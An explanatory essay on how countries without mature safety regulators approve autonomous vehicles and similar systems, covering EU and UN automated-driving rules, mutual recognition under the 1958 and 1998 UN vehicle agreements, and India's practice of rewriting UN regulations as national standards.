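# How countries without mature safety regulators approve imported or homegrown autonomous systems

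## How safety approval works, and what a country without a regulator lacks

Safety approval is a public authority's decision on whether a product may be sold or used. Governments have long approved cars, aircraft and medical devices this way. Autonomous systems, in which software makes decisions that a trained person used to make, are harder to examine. An inspector can measure a brake disc, but no single measurement can show whether a driverless taxi, a program that reads chest X-rays or a general-purpose AI model is safe.

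A mature regulator can assess a product itself, refuse it, monitor it in use and have it withdrawn. Most countries have no such regulator for autonomous systems, but foreign and domestic companies supply these systems anyway. Governments must then decide how to respond, even if they choose to do nothing. The full approval procedure, shown here for a car with an automated driving system (ADS), helps explain their choices.

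SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, which PRS India's *Autonomous Vehicles*, a brief for Indian legislators, sets out in a table. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. At Level 0 the system at most warns the driver, at Level 1 it helps with speed or lane keeping, and at Level 2 it handles both speed and steering while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system drives by itself but may need the human to take over. A Level 4 system needs no driver within defined conditions, such as the streets of one city. The robotaxis of San Francisco and Wuhan are Level 4. A Level 5 system would need no driver anywhere, and PRS India lists no example of one. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work, including roads, weather and speeds, its operational design domain. Approval of a Level 4 car is therefore always limited to particular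 places.

### From design to road

The maker starts from a set of requirements. The European Union has had one since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers driverless vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Some of the requirements are plain numbers. At up to 60 km/h the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in clear view who crosses at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must shed at least 20 km/h before impact. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

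$$\frac{v}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ the assumed maximum braking (6 m/s²), $\rho$ the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake and $\tau$ the 0.3 seconds allowed for reaching full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds. For a bus with standing passengers the rule assumes much gentler braking, and the figure rises to 3.63 seconds.

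The central requirement, that the system be free of "unreasonable risk", is vaguer. It means the system may not be more dangerous than a human-driven vehicle doing comparable work in the same conditions. A footnote gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on EU accident data, but the maker may argue for a different measure. No authority could confirm such a figure by testing before sale, since a thousand cars running day and night would need more than a year to log ten million hours.

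So the maker has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The newer United Nations rules for automated driving take the same approach. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft of those rules emphasised the safety case and set no single performance threshold.

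Under the EU procedure, the maker's evidence comes in three parts. A short information document accompanies the application, and a formal package describes the system, its limits and its safety concept. The third part, the analysis of hazards and how the system handles them, is the most sensitive. It stays with the maker, who must let the authority's inspectors examine it, for instance at the maker's engineering offices. The authority also audits the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to end of use, and issues a separate certificate for it that lasts at most three years.

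The authority, or a technical service (a laboratory or audit body it has designated), then tests selected functions on a track and watches the car in real traffic. It simulates faults in individual units to see how the car reacts. It also picks awkward situations, such as an object that is hard to detect or an absent remote operator. The maker may use simulation for scenarios that are hard to stage, but not in place of the required physical tests. These checks are only a sample, or "targeted spot checks" in the regulation's words, and most of the evidence in the file still comes from the maker.

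If the authority is satisfied, it issues a type approval, a certificate that the design meets the requirements. Because the certificate covers a type, somebody also has to check that the cars built later match it, a step called conformity of production. Software can change a car after it leaves the factory, so the EU procedure ties the approval to a software identification number, and a change that alters the approved function needs a new number. A UN driver-assistance regulation published by UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts the vehicle rules, has a similar sequence of chapters: application, approval, monitoring, software identification, changes to the type, conformity of production, and penalties.

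Once the cars are on the road, the maker must collect data on incidents and report the relevant ones to the authorities. If a serious fault appears, the last step is a recall, in which the maker repairs the cars, updates their software or takes them out of use. The maker remains responsible for the system's safety throughout, whether or not it has been certified.

Type approval alone also doesn't give a driverless vehicle the right to drive, because EU member states may still regulate how such vehicles operate in their traffic. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the scheme allowed at most 1,500 registrations of each driverless vehicle type per year across the Union. The Commission is now lifting that cap, starting with self-parking cars that move at 30 km/h or less.

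The UN counterpart, approved in June 2026, has much the same parts. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists audited safety management, credible test environments, continuous monitoring and an on-board data recorder. The version meant for type approval, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force because governments have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026).

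### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, an authority examines a vehicle before it can be sold. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the maker declares that the vehicle meets the rules and sells it, and the authority checks afterwards. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says that countries can apply the UN's global technical regulation through either system, but No. 185 only through type approval.

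The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has not committed to adopting the draft UN regulation. Its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comment on the draft. It explained that each party to the underlying agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of such a regulation through its national process, or to explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA's own standards do not fit automated vehicles well. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reviewed 81 federal vehicle standards to find where manufacturers might have trouble showing that automated vehicles comply.

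Under self-certification, a regulator needs no less expertise, but it needs it once vehicles are on the road, when investigators must be able to spot a pattern of failures and force a recall. Investigators need data to do this. NHTSA requires incident reports for automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance, and in 2026 it sought to renew the requirement in a lighter form.

The difference matters to an importing country because a type-approved car comes with a certificate from an authority that has examined it, while a self-certified car comes with only the maker's declaration. A country that accepts the declaration is trusting the maker and a foreign agency whose main tool, the recall, applies only in the agency's own country.

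### What a regulator consists of

The procedure above draws on at least six separate things: legal powers, specialists, laboratories, access to the maker's evidence, incident data and the power to withdraw a product. A country can have some of these without the others.

Legal powers come first because the others depend on them. If the law assumes a human driver, an authority may have no basis for approving a driverless car or setting conditions on it. PRS India identifies six Indian statutes that may need amending for autonomous vehicles, on subjects from vehicle registration and liability to data protection and telecommunications.

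Specialists who can judge whether the argument in a safety case holds are scarcer than the rules suggest, and the rules leave a lot to their judgment. For self-parking cars, the EU text leaves the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria itself. The UN's guidance on how to interpret its new requirements, and what evidence to expect, is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible adoption date.

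The UN system does not require such people in every country. It distinguishes the granting authority, which issues an approval, from the receiving authority, whose country must accept it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend the draft new UN Regulation on ADS* reports that at a working-party session in January 2026, the Swiss delegate asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities covered receiving authorities, and the British delegate answered that it covered only granting ones. This is a sensible way to save work, but it also means that a country can take part in the system without employing anyone who could judge what it accepts.

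Laboratories are easier to obtain, since an authority can designate an outside technical service. Access to the maker's evidence is probably the hardest to get. A maker shows its hazard analysis to an authority that controls entry to a market it wants, and a small country's market may not matter enough to the maker. Incident data are hard to get for a similar reason, and a fleet of fifty cars will have too few crashes to reveal much, so a small country needs other countries' reports as well as its own. The power to withdraw a product is the easiest to write into law, but using it well requires the other five.

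Many countries have some parts of a safety approval system but lack others. India has agencies that test vehicles but no approval route for driverless cars. Australia belongs to the UN agreement under which countries accept each other's vehicle approvals, but it issues no type approvals of its own. The United States has investigators, incident data and recalls, but does not approve cars before sale. More commonly, a government has full legal power to keep a car off its roads but no staff with the expertise to judge whether it should.

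### Five responses

Faced with a product it cannot fully judge, a government has roughly five options.

- It can recognise or rely on a foreign approval. Singapore's health regulator gives a shortened review to medical devices that certain foreign regulators have already approved.
- It can rewrite a foreign standard as a national one. China's rule for automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.
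- It can issue local permits. The United Arab Emirates admits imported robotaxis this way.
- It can refuse. The lack of an approval route in India amounts to refusal, without anyone having to examine a car.
- It can let the product in unexamined. An AI model on a public website usually reaches a country's users before any authority there has looked at it.

Countries can combine these approaches, and rich countries with capable regulators also use the first two to save effort. Permits do the most to make up for missing expertise, because even an office that understands little of the software can use them to limit the harm a wrong judgement would do. PRS India describes permits that restrict driverless vehicles to designated areas, certain hours and certain weather, sometimes with a human observer in the vehicle or watching remotely.

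The first option can mean either reliance or recognition. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, distinguishes the two in *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026). Reliance means giving significant weight to another authority's assessment while reaching one's own decision, and the relying authority stays "independent, responsible and accountable". Recognition means accepting the other authority's decision with little or no further review. The forum takes its definition of reliance from the World Health Organization, which also grades national regulators by maturity.

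Singapore's shortened review is an example of reliance, since the regulator can ask for more information and makes the final decision. An agreement between Australia and the United Kingdom is an example of recognition, since the British side accepts some Australian certificates for medical devices without further review. The forum classes recognition as a type of reliance. Other forms of reliance require at least a few people who can read a foreign assessment and notice what it leaves out, but recognition can work without them once somebody has established that the foreign requirements are good enough to satisfy the domestic ones. If that judgement was wrong, or goes out of date, no later step is likely to catch the mistake.

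### When a foreign approval is good evidence

A foreign certificate shows that some authority approved some version of a product. Five conditions determine how much a government can learn from it about the product under review.

The foreign examiner must have assessed the same version that the receiving country is approving. The medical-device forum calls this "sameness" and points to the Brazilian regulator's test, under which specifications, intended use, maker, manufacturing process and study results must all match. Confirming this is a matter of paperwork for a scalpel, but the check must be repeated for software because the maker can replace it overnight. The EU's software number helps only if the receiving country checks it after every update. The maker also defines the number, so the check depends partly on the maker's honesty about which changes matter.

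The tests must cover local conditions. EU scenarios include animals and debris in the lane, but the certificate doesn't show whether they include enough of them for Indian roads, where PRS India expects potholes, unmarked road works and stray animals to add to the risk. Traffic rules and safety targets also differ. A car that matches a careful European bus driver has met a target based on European accident figures. The tests can therefore fail to cover local conditions even when the foreign authority did its work perfectly, and I wouldn't expect any amount of trust between regulators to fix this.

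The examiner must have been independent of the maker, but a certificate doesn't show whether the authority examined the design itself or just signed what the maker's engineers gave it. Full independence is rare, since even a strict examiner relies largely on the maker's documents and checks only a sample of the rest. It matters more whether the examiner chose the samples and was in a position to refuse approval. Foreign aviation authorities learned after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes how hard this is to judge from outside.

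A country that relies on another regulator's approval must receive the evidence behind it and news of later failures, because some faults show only after years of use. The forum describes a regulator with few resources for monitoring devices on the market. It arranges to receive another regulator's decisions on safety withdrawals, then decides whether to act at home. The forum advises authorities to start with public information and reporting duties on the maker, because agreements to share confidential files take a long time and the foreign authority may not be able to offer one. Without such a channel, a country can go on accepting a product that the authority that first approved it has already withdrawn. Under the EU's driverless-vehicle rules, incident reports go to EU and member-state authorities, so a government outside the Union has to arrange to get its own copies.

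Finally, a country that relies on foreign approvals must be able to suspend a permit, block a registration or order a fleet off the road, because a warning from abroad is of little use without those powers. The EU lets its member states keep a say over driverless vehicles in traffic, even though they share one approval system and, by world standards, trust each other's authorities a great deal. A country with no examiners of its own has more reason to keep that power, since it will usually learn of a fault late and from somebody else.

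## The UN vehicle agreements: accepting another country's approval

Under a 1958 treaty, countries agree on technical regulations for vehicles and vehicle parts, and a country that applies a regulation must accept every product that another party has approved under it. A second treaty, from 1998, sets shared technical rules but leaves approval to each country. UNECE hosts both treaties, and the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a body of government delegates, writes the rules.

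On 24 June 2026, WP.29 voted for two rules on automated driving: UN Regulation No. 185 under the older treaty and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 under the newer one. A country without engineers or a laboratory can do little with a technical text alone. Under the older treaty, it can accept a certificate that another country has already issued, but the treaty also limits what it may do afterwards.

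### How an approval travels

Under the third revision of the 1958 Agreement (United Nations, 2016), now in force, authorities approve a vehicle separately under each regulation, such as those for steering, emergency braking and fire risk. A maker may apply to the approval authority of only one party to the agreement, but it can choose which. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, runs or supervises the tests on the variant of the vehicle likely to do worst. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building to the approved design, and must review this at least every three years.

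The approval number shows which country examined the product. In `E4*58R00/00*0004*02`, an example from the treaty, E4 stands for the Netherlands and 58 for the regulation, while 0004 marks the fourth approval the Netherlands issued under that regulation and 02 marks the approval's second extension. If the maker changes the design, it must go back to the same authority, which decides whether the change needs new tests. Other countries learn of the decision but have no part in it. This matters more for a car whose driving software changes every few weeks than for a part such as a headlamp.

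A country doesn't need its own laboratory, even to issue approvals. It can designate a technical service to supervise tests in the maker's facilities, and several countries may designate the same one. The service must be free of outside influence on its results, and a competent authority must review its assessment at least every three years. Where a regulation allows, the maker can act as the technical service for tests in its own laboratory. Article 2 makes technical competence a condition for granting approvals, but the treaty has no procedure for outsiders to inspect an approval authority.

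A WP.29 working paper listed on the website GlobalAutoRegs objects to approvals issued to organisations that are neither vehicle makers nor their authorised representatives. It asks WP.29 to declare the practice unacceptable and to develop a way of verifying the qualifications of technical services' experts. An importing country can't tell from an approval number how thorough the approval was, but it can use the number to identify which authority to ask.

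### What a party must accept

Under Article 3, a party that applies a regulation must accept approvals under it for its own market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". Unless the regulation provides otherwise, a ministry can't require a local road test or an extra safety report before sale. The party may keep its national rules, but it must accept a UN approval under the latest version of the regulation as an alternative.

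A party can avoid this duty only by declining the whole regulation. It can do so when it joins the treaty, when WP.29 produces a new regulation, or at any later time with a year's notice, during which it must keep accepting approvals. It can't apply No. 185 but refuse one manufacturer's car or the certificates of an authority it distrusts. The treaty allows such selective refusal only for exemption approvals, which cover new technology that conflicts with an existing regulation. A party can refuse one of these by giving notice that it disagrees.

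A new regulation takes effect for every party that hasn't declined it in writing. This is awkward for a ministry with few staff, because a government that ignores the notice acquires a duty to accept approvals. Several countries declared on joining that they would apply no regulations, but it's unclear how far this protects them from new ones, because the treaty clause that allows this declaration covers only the regulations "then annexed".

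### When an approved car turns out to be dangerous

Suppose Nigeria, a party since 2018, applies Regulation No. 185, and approved driverless cars start hitting motorcycles in Lagos. Nigeria can use Article 4 if the cars don't match the approved type or don't meet the regulation. It then informs the authority that issued the approval, which must see that the fault is corrected. If the fault concerns a technical requirement, the issuing authority must also inform all other parties immediately, and any of them may ban the sale and use of the vehicle until it is fixed. The issuing authority must withdraw the approval if the fault isn't corrected within three months. It can extend this deadline by up to three months if no party applying the regulation objects.

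A country without a laboratory can therefore act on somebody else's discovery. If Japan finds the fault, Nigeria may ban the car too.

However, Article 4 covers only non-conformity and has no clause for a car that matches its certificate and meets the regulation but is still dangerous. Japan and the European Commission tried to add a safeguard clause for such cars in 2011. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Revision of Article 4 of the 1958 Agreement* (2011), Germany answered that the clause could undermine mutual recognition. OICA, the international association of car makers, objected that it would let one party act differently from the rest, when the outcome of a dispute should apply to everyone. Japan conceded that the clause would need protection against abuse. The revision that followed five years later has no safeguard clause for these cars.

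The objection has some merit. A government that wants to protect a local car maker can always find something unsafe about an import, and a treaty that let it act on that finding alone would soon stop working. But the burden falls mostly on countries that take no part in approving vehicles. A country with its own experts can push for a better regulation or dispute the evidence with the authority that granted the approval, while a country without them has to wait for someone else to notice the problem.

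No. 185 may make this gap smaller than for ordinary parts. A headlamp conforms if it passes its tests, even if it performs badly on a foggy road, but No. 185 requires a driverless car to pose no unreasonable risk. A government could therefore argue that a car which keeps hitting motorcycles doesn't meet the regulation, and that Article 4 applies. It would be disputing a safety case written by the maker and accepted by a foreign authority, and its own evidence might be a dozen police reports. If the granting authority disagreed, the two sides would review the approval together and, if they still disagreed, take the dispute to WP.29's working parties. The treaty sets no deadline for the working parties to decide.

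A country's other option is to restrict the car through traffic law. Article 3 covers placing vehicles on the market and their conformity with national vehicle legislation. Under that wording, a government that must allow the car to be sold can still decide where, when and whether it may drive itself on public roads, as EU member states do. This is probably the most useful power left to a country that can't examine the car.

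### Who has joined, and who issues approvals

The United Nations status list of March 2026 shows 60 parties, including Egypt, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines, South Africa, Thailand, Tunisia, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Viet Nam. Nine countries have joined since the start of 2018, and of those only Andorra is rich.

Membership is a poor guide to which regulations a country accepts. Thailand and Viet Nam declared when they joined that they would not be bound by any regulation, and South Africa excluded a long list of regulations by number. Some of these declarations are also out of date. Belgium is still listed as bound by no regulations, although it has applied many of them through the European Union for decades.

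The list doesn't show which parties issue approvals. The nearest evidence comes from DETA, the secure database authorities use to exchange approval documents. A 2026 report summarised by GlobalAutoRegs counts about 153,300 approvals in it, uploaded by 23 approval authorities. Twenty-three is few compared with 60 parties, even allowing for authorities that issue approvals without uploading them, and for the EU, which is a party but leaves issuing to its member states. This suggests that most parties mainly accept other countries' approvals. The summary doesn't name the 23 authorities, however, so it doesn't show whether a particular country, such as Malaysia, examines vehicles itself.

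Australia openly helps shape the UN regulations while issuing no approvals under them. It joined the 1958 Agreement in 2000, declaring that no regulation would bind it until further notice, and began to apply a number of them only in December 2024. When its delegate reported this to WP.29 in March 2025, the chair reminded the parties of their mutual recognition obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of the 1958 Agreement, of the annexed UN Regulations*. In January 2026 its delegate welcomed the recognition by the drafters of Regulation No. 185 that Australia issues no approvals, and said the forum had given Australia a chance to influence the work. In October it hosted the drafting group in Sydney and proposed a framework for the next phase.

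Australia's example shows that a country can help write the rules without ever approving a car. But Australia has engineers to send, and many of the newer parties may not. If Uganda approved no cars and sent no engineers, it would be accepting rules and certificates written by others.

India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates aren't parties to the treaty, but countries outside it can still use its text. India rewrites UN regulations as national standards, and Israel could similarly base its own rules for driverless cars on No. 185. Countries outside the treaty don't have to recognise anyone else's approvals. They also have no right to see the approving authority's file, because the treaty reserves that right for parties applying the regulation.

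### The 1998 Agreement: a text without a certificate

The United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) was designed to include countries that don't use type approval, above all the United States. The regulations established under it contain requirements and test methods, but no country has to accept another's approval under them.

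WP.29's members establish a global regulation by consensus, so any party present and voting can block it by objecting. The objector must explain its objection in writing within 60 days, or its vote counts as a vote in favour. A party that votes for a regulation must submit it to its own rule-making process and try to decide quickly. It may still decide not to adopt the regulation, but it must report that decision and its reasons within 60 days. If it hasn't decided after a year, it must file a status report every year until it does. A party that abstains has none of these duties. Countries may also let in products that meet a global regulation without adopting the text into law, as long as they say so.

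The treaty allows a regulation to contain alternative levels of stringency, with matching test procedures, where countries need them, developing countries in particular. This makes sense for an exhaust limit, which a country can set higher or lower. It helps less with automated driving, where the hard part is judging the manufacturer's safety argument, because a lower safety target doesn't make that any easier.

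The 1998 treaty gives a government without experts more freedom than the 1958 treaty, because the government can refuse any regulation. But it also gives less help, since the government must find somebody to apply any regulation it adopts.

### Two rules for automated driving

GTR No. 26 became an established global regulation on the day of the vote, but it has no effect on manufacturers until a country adopts it. The six-month period for objecting to No. 185 began with the United Nations notice of 30 July 2026 and ends in late January 2027. Unless enough parties object, No. 185 takes effect on the day of its adoption, so press reports giving an earlier date are wrong.

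More than one-fifth of the 60 parties, or at least 13, must object to block No. 185. The eleven developing countries named above would fall two short even if they all objected, while the European Union, which votes with the weight of its member states, could block the regulation alone. The threshold matters less than it seems, since any country can decline No. 185 for itself, though it must send the letter to do so.

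The two rules have nearly the same technical content. No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers. The automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reports. The draft guidance treats the "competent and careful" driver as a general concept and does not presume that any one method of applying it is best. Under an amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the maker should explain how it applies the concept and take account of country-specific factors. Two makers could therefore meet the benchmark in different ways.

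Like the EU procedure, the rules combine an audited safety management system and a safety case with monitoring on the road. They also require a data recorder. The maker must run virtual, track and real-world tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For virtual tests, it must show that the simulator predicts what the real car does. Track tests check chosen manoeuvres under controlled conditions, and tests on public roads expose the system to situations nobody anticipated.

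According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This makes sense because a fixed list of tests would cover a tiny part of what a driverless car encounters, and a manufacturer could tune the system to pass it. But it also means that approval depends more on judgement and less on measurement.

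A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that some requirements in No. 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. It asked whether WP.29 should align the assessment chapter with the rest, simplify it or remove it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that drafters also disagreed about when to finish the guidance, because some countries wanted it early and others feared that a changed timetable would disrupt their national procedures. If No. 185 takes effect in January, authorities could start granting approvals about two months before WP.29 votes on the guidance.

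### What a receiving authority can check

Under older regulations, a country that doubted the certificate for a part such as a headlamp could buy one, pay a laboratory anywhere in the world to repeat the test, and report a failure under Article 4. A safety case is harder to check because it has no test that is as easy to repeat, so the country has to read it and consider what the manufacturer may have left out.

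Under Article 5 of the treaty, a party applying the regulation can ask the granting authority for a copy of all relevant information on which it based its decision. It can also ask for a list of the approvals that authority has refused or withdrawn. This right is strong because it doesn't depend on the maker's interest in the country's market, but it may not cover everything. If the maker keeps the hazard analysis, as under the EU's rules, the granting authority has no copy to send. Article 5, as worded, also doesn't cover reports that arrive after approval and don't lead to a withdrawal.

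Even an office with two or three capable people could run useful checks on such a file. They could confirm in DETA that the approval exists, look up which technical service did the tests, and ask for the report on that service's competence. They could compare the operational design domain with their own roads, since a system approved for divided motorways isn't approved for a market street. They could also look for evidence on local hazards, such as animals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that an annex of No. 185 describes animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. These checks could reveal that nobody tested the car for the place where it will drive, but they wouldn't show that it is safe.

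Reports from the road may be easier to use than the safety case. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on measures that give warning before a crash. The researchers used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well each measure separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A small fleet has far more near-crashes than crashes, so the receiving country could use such measures to find a problem before anyone is hurt. It would have to obtain the data first, and the measures still need testing on more datasets.

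Other work in the forum would make the receiving authority's job harder. Some newer systems use a single AI model for the entire driving task, from camera image to steering. A Japanese paper lists three concerns about these systems: outsiders can see little of how they reach decisions, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. A Dutch presentation proposes auditing how a company manages its AI, partly to avoid product-specific test procedures and new approvals each time a model changes. This would save manufacturers and the authorities that grant approvals a lot of repeated work, but a country accepting those approvals could verify even less about the car itself.

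Under a British proposal, authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as they already do with tyres and lamps. In a country that builds its own vehicles, a local bus maker could then fit an imported driving system that was already approved. The proposal warns of difficulties, including suppliers withholding information and uncertainty about who is legally responsible. The local authority would have to judge whether the system worked safely in a bus it was not designed for, using separate evidence from the supplier and the bus maker.

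Second-phase negotiations, due to open in The Hague on 7 December 2026, will cover many of these points, as well as mutual recognition of safety management audits. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Separate workshops on applying the new rules began in October 2026 and are open to all WP.29 participants. They may be the cheapest training available to a small ministry.

### Whose traffic rules?

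An automated driving system, unlike a brake, has to follow traffic rules that vary by country, such as who gives way at a roundabout, what a flashing amber light means and whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. Because the manufacturer applies for approval in only one country, that country's authority may end up judging whether the car obeys the laws of twenty others.

Germany has pressed this point over UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier and narrower rule for cars that keep themselves in lane. Germany's proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, would reinstate the granting authority's duty to inform the authorities of other countries where the system is meant to operate. The granting authority would have to do this before issuing the approval and include evidence that the system can follow those countries' traffic rules.

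A more detailed text for the same regulation, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would give receiving authorities at least 30 days' notice, a period for review, and use of the treaty's dispute procedure if they disagreed. For each territory, the maker would have to summarise its assessment of the local traffic rules and the testing done.

OICA and CLEPA, the association of European parts suppliers, oppose compulsory notice before approval. They would support sharing documents on safe operation, and lists of the territories whose rules the system follows, while the approval is under way. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether other countries get a guaranteed pause in which to object. A maker has reason to fear such a pause, since a single slow or hostile ministry could delay a launch everywhere. But a receiving country that notices the car misreads local lane markings needs to say so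 before approval, while the examiner can still refuse. Once the car is approved, Article 3 obliges the country to accept it, and the same comment becomes a formal complaint about another state's decision.

Thirty days would be too short for a ministry without specialists to assess a safety case, but it might be enough to check the maker's summary of the local traffic rules. Local police and road engineers know those rules better than any foreign examiner, and they could spot a mistake about who has priority at a junction without understanding the software. Prior notice would let even a country without a mature regulator contribute this expertise.

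The treaty already requires an authority that has to make a significant interpretation of a regulation to consult the others and allow fourteen days for replies. Under guidance on the UN's cybersecurity regulation, an authority must also upload its cybersecurity information to DETA at least fourteen days before granting a first approval. Other authorities can comment in both cases, but they can't veto the decision.

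In January 2026 Germany said it wanted to see the corresponding text in No. 185 before taking its own proposal further, and agreed to prepare an official document for a later session. The British delegate explained at the same session that competence requirements bind only the authorities that grant approvals. If so, prior notice becomes more important, because the granting authority may be the only one with a duty to understand the car, and it may have no experience of the roads in the country that has to accept its approval.

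## India: UN vehicle rules rewritten as national standards

India has signed the 1998 Agreement, as Desai notes in *Driving Compliance* (2025), a set of slides from the Automotive Research Association of India (ARAI). It has not joined the 1958 Agreement but borrows heavily from the regulations under it. A committee rewrites the UN text as an Indian standard, the road ministry makes the standard binding, and Indian agencies test the vehicles.

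A manufacturer whose car already has UN approvals from the Netherlands normally needs Indian approval too. Much of the engineering and paperwork carries over, because the Indian requirements are close to the UN ones, but the Indian agency makes its own decision and can refuse.

### How a requirement becomes binding

Section 110 of the Motor Vehicles Act 1988 gives the central government power to make rules on the construction and equipment of vehicles. The government uses this power to amend the Central Motor Vehicles Rules 1989, which leave much of the technical detail to separate Automotive Industry Standards (AIS).

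The Automotive Industry Standards Committee, formed in 1997, prepares these standards through panels of manufacturers and test agencies. A second committee approves the text and ARAI publishes it. The standard becomes binding only after the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways publishes a draft rule that cites it, allows 30 days for objections, considers them and issues a final rule.

This last stage can take little more than three months. The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways issued a draft rule on warning sounds for quiet electric vehicles on 23 September 2025 and the final version, *Central Motor Vehicles (First Amendment) Rules, 2025* (2026), on 2 January 2026. The rule requires new models to make a sound that meets AIS-173 from October 2026, and existing models to do so a year later. It cites AIS-173 "as amended from time to time", and that standard applies only until the Bureau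 of Indian Standards, the national standards body, has its own specification in force.

The wording on amendments means that when the committee revises AIS-173, the legal requirement changes without a new rule. This lets India follow UN amendments fairly quickly if the committee keeps up, but it also gives a good deal of influence to the panels, which include manufacturers. An engineer from Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, led the panel on emergency braking for cars. Its members included staff from Honda, BMW and four testing and research institutes.

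ARAI and the International Centre for Automotive Technology (ICAT) are among the designated test agencies. Under the Indian standards on cybersecurity and emergency braking, the test agency also decides whether to approve the vehicle, while in the UN system a separate approval authority decides. Neither Indian standard provides for anyone else to review the test agency's decision. The model report form for emergency braking has two signature lines, both for the test agency, whereas UN forms of this kind reserve the second for the approval authority.

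### Cybersecurity and software updates

The ministry issued a draft on 22 June 2026 that would make vehicle cybersecurity a legal requirement, according to Outlook Business' *MoRTH Proposes Phased Rollout of Cybersecurity Management Systems for Vehicles* (2026). Draft Rule 125-T would require cars, buses, goods vehicles and trailers with at least one electronic control unit to comply with AIS-189. The rule would also cover light four-wheelers with automation at Level 3 or above. Draft Rule 125-U would require compliance with AIS-190, on software updates, and would also cover farm and construction vehicles.

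Under AIS-189, which ARAI published as *Approval of Vehicles with Regards to Cyber Security* (2024), the test agency first assesses the manufacturer. It examines how the manufacturer finds threats, tests its defences and responds to attacks, from development until the last vehicle leaves the road. If satisfied, the agency issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

The agency then assesses the vehicle type. The manufacturer must identify the critical parts, assess the risks against a list of known threats and put defences in place. The agency checks the documents and tests a sample of the defences on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a listed threat or supplied too little information to judge. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work. The agency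 can order improvements or withdraw the company's certificate.

Nearly all of this comes from UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). Clause 4 of AIS-189 is empty where the UN text has its rules on approval marks. Two clauses cite Annexure D for the certificate form, but Annexure D lists threats and the form is in Annexure C. The committee probably dropped the UN annex on approval marks and forgot to update the references.

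The committee also dropped a more important requirement of the UN regulation, that an approval authority explain its assessment method to the other authorities before it grants its first approval. AIS-189 still requires the agency to have competent staff. But cybersecurity assessment depends heavily on judgement, and without this exchange an Indian agency could be too lenient for years before a foreign authority had any chance to notice.

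AIS-190 is likewise based on UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to control their software updates and check whether an update affects an approved function. India also copied the guidance for the regulation. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024) attributes the text it reproduces to the Informal Working Group on Cyber Security and Over the Air issues, the UN group that worked on both regulations. Copying the guidance was sensible because the clauses alone don't specify what evidence an inspector should accept. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 189* (2024) is also for both manufacturers and the agencies assessing them.

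Abidi (2026), in *India Drafts Mandatory Cybersecurity, Software-Update Rules for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the proposed dates. The rules would apply first to vehicles at Level 3 and above, in October 2026 for new models and April 2027 for existing ones. Vehicles that receive updates over the air would follow in April and October 2028, and all others with updatable software in October 2029. Starting with Level 3 makes sense because an attacker may gain control of a car that nobody is watching. However, the earliest deadline would apply to few, if any, vehicles in India, which has no approval route for driverless cars.

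The rules don't appear to be final. The first deadline has passed, but there was no sign of a final notification by early December 2026. Until the ministry issues one, neither standard is compulsory under these rules.

### Driver assistance for trucks, buses and cars

Driver assistance rules have moved further, though later than planned. Motorindia's *Govt. Moves to Mandate ADAS, AEBS & Stability Systems for CVs* describes a package the ministry proposed in March 2025 for buses and for goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. It included automatic emergency braking and warnings for driver drowsiness, lane departure, and people in the blind spot or directly in front of a vehicle about to move off. For most of these systems, the draft set deadlines of April 2026 for new models and October 2026 for existing ones.

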